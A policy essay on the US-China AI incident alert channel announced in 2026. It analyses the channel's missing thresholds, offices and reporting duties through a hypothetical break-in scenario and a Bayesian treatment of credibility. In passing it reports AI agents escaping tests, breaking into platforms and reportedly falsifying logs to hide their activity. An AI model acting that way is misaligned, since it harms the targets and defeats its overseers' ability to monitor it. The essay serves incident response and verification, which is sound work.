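The accounts that Brookings and Tsinghua have published describe scheduled meetings and imagined crises, not messages exchanged during a real AI incident. Most were published before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and participants might keep a successful contact secret. They also had little reason to call each other about that attack, because both companies involved were American.

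American and Chinese experts might have more reason to call each other after an AI incident spread from one country to the other. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao warns that governments may increasingly mistake AI failures for hostile acts. If an American AI agent disabled computers at a Chinese port and Beijing refused official calls, an American expert could telephone a Chinese colleague and explain how a similar agent had escaped from a test. That might persuade officials in Beijing to consider whether the incident was an accident before they retaliated.

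The Chinese expert would have to ask whether the caller was speaking privately or for Washington, and report the answer along with the explanation. If the American also said the agent was now under control, the Chinese expert should ask who had confirmed it, because a former official at a think tank would probably have heard it secondhand.

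## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 would link the two governments themselves, unlike a telephone call between experts, which commits neither government. It appears to be the first alert channel for AI that any two countries have announced. Two months after the announcement, neither government had published a threshold for using the channel or named an office that would answer.

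### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides did not meet again on the subject before Biden left office.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks in Beijing in May 2026. In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. His counterpart was He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade negotiations. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism",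 according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

The White House announced the channel on the night of 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry listed it among the summit's results. The two governments reached agreement only five days after the proposal, probably because the published terms commit them to so little.

On 28 September a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel. He also tied the talks with Washington to the vision of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Beijing uses that phrase for the relationship as a whole, so the AI talks could suffer if the relationship worsened.

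Bessent gave the fullest public account of the channel's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

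The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little. Xinhua's account says the two governments will draw up an action plan for the whole relationship but does not mention the channel. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" the next day but gave no details of what they would cover or when anyone would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

### The November round and the Miami summit

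The two governments had also promised to hold another round of the AI dialogue in November. VOA expected it around the time of the Shenzhen summit, but five days after the summit the Chinese news site Caixin still described it as due that month. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) gives the date as 27 November and says officials were preparing the agenda and participant list under the trade mechanism.

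It is unclear whether the round took place. Neither government is known to have published a result, so there is no public evidence that the round settled any of the channel's terms. Gilad Abiri's commentary on the Caixin page, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had also put pre-release testing on the agenda. Such measures could prevent some incidents, but the agents in both 2026 break-ins belonged to systems still in training or testing, so a check just before release would have come too late.

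Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. Press reports about Miami mostly concern chips and trade. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that a new American restriction on chip exports took effect on the day the two men met in Shenzhen, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The leaders may therefore leave the channel to their officials.

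### What is public

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Is the channel working? | Bessent described it in November as something the governments were still establishing |
| What triggers an alert? | An "incident" in the September texts, a "serious incident" in Bessent's speech, with no definition of either |
| Who sends it? | Bessent spoke of a government reporting an incident that involves its own models |
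| Which offices send and receive it? | None named |
| Who staffs them? | No answer |
| How fast must they act? | Bessent spoke of swift notice but gave no number of hours |
| What must companies report? | No answer |
| How will the recipient protect sensitive information? | No answer |
| What happens after an alert? | No answer |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) identifies most of these gaps. Some may be gaps only in the public record, because officials could have settled more than they have announced, and governments have good reason not to publish a duty office's telephone number. But governments cannot keep companies' duties secret, because the companies would have to know about them.

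An earlier agreement shows how much the two countries have been willing to publish. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed on a dialogue about cybercrime, with a hotline for problems with either country's requests for help. The White House announced which American cabinet members would lead the dialogue, which Chinese ministries would take part, and that the two sides would meet twice a year. A company or police force could work out from this whom to ask, though it was still far from an emergency procedure.

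### What experts think the channel needs

Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

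The choice between these triggers would largely determine how often anyone used the channel. A break-in like the one at the Medicare portal would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. If even a tenth of the organisations OpenAI has warned about its agents were Chinese, Triolo's test would produce regular messages, while Chan's might produce none for years.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government could use the channel to report someone else's attack, though it would be unlikely to announce its own. For example, if an American company caught criminals using its model against Chinese banks, Washington would lose little by passing on a warning.

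Triolo thinks both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and could then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The laws in California and New York only partly meet this need because companies report to state officials, who would still have to inform Washington. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But those rules seem aimed mainly at organisations whose own networks are affected, so a developer whose agent has broken into someone else's network may not think they apply to it.

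The experts also considered who should receive an alert. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson says that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, word should quickly reach both countries' leaders. These proposals complement each other, because technical staff could do what most alerts would require, such as comparing internet addresses and blocking traffic, but could not call off a retaliation. Staff might also delay a message because they don't see its importance, as KGB officials did when they held up Feklisov's report for hours in 1962. The two governments could agree that technical staff must pass an alert upwards within an hour if it concerns hospitals, power supplies or military systems.

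So far, the officials publicly associated with the channel are Bessent and He, who manage trade and finance. Both can reach their presidents, which gives the channel some weight, but neither is an obvious person to contact about an urgent technical incident such as a compromised server.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, stress in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Milley's staff had to spend days arranging his calls to Beijing in 2020 and 2021, which supports their point. The habit could begin with a monthly test message and a reply within a fixed time. Officials on each side would then learn who usually answers, and a missed reply would reveal a fault before an emergency.

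### An alert from Washington to Beijing

Suppose that agents an American company is testing break into a platform in Hangzhou that hosts Chinese AI models, on the same timetable as the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents get in on day 1, the platform stops them on day 3, and the company discovers on day 10 that the agents were its own.

1. **The victim reports the attack.** The platform tells the Chinese authorities during the first three days. They know that something automated is stealing private code, and they may have an internet address in the United States. *No published answer: may the victim's government use the channel to ask whether the attacker is an American system, and must Washington reply?*
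2. **The developer finds out.** On day 10 the company's engineers find the platform's credentials among their agents' files. *No published answer: must the company tell Washington, and how soon?*
3. **Washington judges the incident.** Nobody has been hurt, but the agents have copied valuable code. Triolo's trigger would cover this, while Chan's would probably not unless the losses were large. *No published answer: what counts as serious, and who decides if American agencies disagree?*
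4. **Someone sends the alert.** It is 3 p.m. in Washington and 3 a.m. in Beijing. *No published answer: which office sends the alert, which receives it, and does anyone work there at night?*
5. **The sender chooses what to include.** The agents got in through a flaw in widely used software. Beijing needs to know about it to protect other platforms, but Chinese hackers could use the same flaw against American companies. *No published answer: what must an alert contain, and with whom may the recipient share it?*
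6. **Beijing replies.** An official wants to know whether the agents entered any other Chinese systems. *No published answer: how soon must Beijing acknowledge the alert, and which questions must Washington answer?*
7. **The company stops the agents.** It may still be running the same kind of test, as OpenAI was in July. *No published answer: must the sender's government make the company stop, and who confirms that it has?*
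8. **The governments close the case.** A week later the company finds that its first account was wrong, as OpenAI did after it notified Australia. *No published answer: must Washington send corrections, and who declares the incident over?*

Even with seven of these gaps filled, the channel would be slow without the right to ask questions that is missing at the first step. If Washington can only report what a company has told it, the earliest possible alert comes on day 10, a week after the attack ended. With a right to ask questions, contact could happen on day 1 or 2. Beijing would send the suspicious address, Washington would ask the company that used it, and the company could check its tests while the agents were still active.

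Asking is also risky for Beijing, because sending the address would reveal that someone had broken into the platform and how much Chinese investigators had found. If the attacker was an American intelligence service after all, it would learn that it had been caught. Chinese officials might therefore ask only about attacks they already suspected were accidents, or ones so damaging that secrecy no longer mattered.

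### Believing that it was an accident

Even after a prompt and detailed alert, Chinese officials would have to decide whether American AI agents had really stolen the code by accident. An intelligence service would have wanted the code, and a government that had ordered the theft would probably give the same explanation once caught.

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that a technical event could look like an attack because the two countries don't share criteria for alerts or an idea of how to respond. Americans would have the same difficulty with a Chinese alert. On 20 November, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An American official who shared that view would start out thinking that a break-in by a Chinese model was unlikely to be innocent.

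The recipient can treat each piece of evidence as a multiplier on the odds of an accident:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence, if an accident) / P(evidence, if an attack)

Suppose Chinese officials start with a 20 percent chance that the break-in was an accident. A government whose company had lost control of its agents would certainly say so in its alert. If an attacking government would make the same claim 90 percent of the time, the claim raises the probability only to 22 percent. If Washington also supplies records that match the victim's own, which might happen in 80 percent of accidents but only 20 percent of attacks, the probability rises to 53 percent. If the alert also arrived before the victim had noticed anything, which might happen in 60 percent of accidents and 15 percent of attacks, it reaches 82 percent.

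These figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes the pieces of evidence are independent. A government that planned an attack with a cover story would forge the records and time the alert to match, so the last figure is probably too high. Even so, the recipient learns most from evidence that would be hard or expensive for an attacker to produce.

**Logs**, the records of what the agents did, are the most direct evidence. They could show that the company had set an ordinary test and that nobody had told the agents to attack. But a rival would value them, because they could also reveal how the company trains and tests its models, what those models can do, and which flaws the models have found in other people's software. Even an honest government could hand over false records, because agents can falsify logs to hide their activity, as they reportedly did in the July attack, according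 to VOA, citing Reuters.

Washington could limit both problems by sending only the entries that describe contact with the victim's systems. The victim already knows most of what these entries contain, and could compare them with its own records, which the agents would have found harder to alter without leaving traces. The company could also send a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete logs, a short code that reveals nothing about their contents but changes if anyone edits them. If the governments later agreed to let a trusted investigator examine the logs, the investigator could use the fingerprint to prove that nobody had changed them since the alert, but not that they were accurate to begin with.

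**A shutdown that the other side can observe** is quicker to arrange. Washington could announce that the company would cut off its agents at a stated minute, and Chinese technicians could watch the traffic stop. This would confirm that the company controlled the agents and help the technicians identify the agents' traffic. It would also show a rival how fast the company can switch off its systems. The shutdown would be much weaker evidence of innocence than of control, because an attacker can also stop on command. An official in Beijing could reasonably ask why the company had not shut the agents down a week earlier.

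**Earlier notifications** would probably be the most persuasive, though they take years to build up. If Washington had already reported twenty small incidents, including embarrassing ones that Beijing would never have discovered, Beijing would find the twenty-first report easier to believe. Honest reports would expose the United States, because together they would show how often American companies lose control of their agents and where their safeguards are weak. China would have to accept the same exposure. A government could still spend years earning trust in order to hide one large attack, but it would reveal a good deal about its own weaknesses in the process.

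Triolo's lower trigger would therefore let officials practise on break-ins that did little damage before they had to handle a serious case. Under Chan's higher trigger, the first message on the channel might concern an incident endangering hospital patients. The governments could keep the volume of messages manageable by sending minor cases in a weekly batch and reserving urgent alerts for serious harm.

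Damage in the sender's own country is weaker evidence of an accident than it seems. The 2017 NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, also hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

Beijing can act on an alert before deciding whether to believe it. Its technicians can block the addresses listed in the alert and check for themselves whether the traffic was hostile. They should be more careful about instructions they cannot check, such as advice to install a particular piece of software. The decision whether to retaliate does depend on whether officials believe the alert, and the main benefit of an alert may be that it gives them a reason to delay that decision for a few days while better evidence comes in.

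### Is a thin channel worth having?

A warning can be useful even if it contains little. A list of addresses and the words "we are stopping this" would have given Hugging Face's investigators most of what they needed in July. With a named office to contact, the sender would also not have to search for the right recipient, a step that went wrong in Australia. The Cold War hotline had no list of triggers either. Leaders in Washington and Moscow judged for themselves what counted as an emergency, and the line proved its value four years after it opened.

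The 1963 hotline agreement specified the practical arrangements, but nobody has published equivalents for the AI channel. The hotline's users were also heads of government, who could usually recognise a nuclear crisis without a definition, whereas an engineer looking at odd network traffic needs more help recognising an AI incident.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still expects dialogue to help each government understand the dangers of advanced AI and build some confidence in the other. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also considers a conversation about risks the most realistic first step. That is a sensible goal for the dialogue, but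 talking every few months does not put anyone in place to answer the channel.

Triolo believes an incident channel could stay useful when relations are tense, as long as both sides protect sensitive information. Bessent helped by keeping chip controls out of his proposal. But China runs the dialogue under the trade mechanism, where a dispute about chips could easily spread to it. China has cut off military contacts during past disputes. If the trade truce collapses in January, the AI channel could close just as the two governments become more suspicious of each other.

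Sceptics see the three summits of 2026 mainly as a way for Xi to gain time. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* that they achieved Beijing's goal, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". He was speaking about the summits in general, though, and an alert channel is one of the few results that would benefit both countries equally. The Chinese economist Cui Fan suggests in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. If Chinese leaders agree, they may worry that exchanging safety information will mostly benefit the country that is ahead.

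The best evidence for calling the channel symbolic is the lack of domestic work to support it. During the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, VOA reports. A national duty to report incidents would not contradict that position, since he was objecting to global rules. But without such a duty, or very reliable voluntary reporting, the US government will often have nothing to send through the channel.

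A channel that carries no warnings could even do harm. Before September 2026, Beijing would have drawn no conclusion if Washington said nothing about an American agent in a Chinese network. Now that both governments have promised to warn each other, Chinese officials who find such an agent may take silence to mean that Washington sent it or wanted to hide it. But the company might not have noticed yet, or might have told only a state office in California. This risk will grow as people come to rely on the channel, which is a good reason to adopt a reporting requirement for companies before spending much time negotiating the exact definition of an incident.

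Simpler steps do not require a new law. Each government could name an office that is open day and night, and the two could exchange a test message and agree that either side may ask a question. Their technical staff could do this in a few weeks, with or without a summit in Miami.
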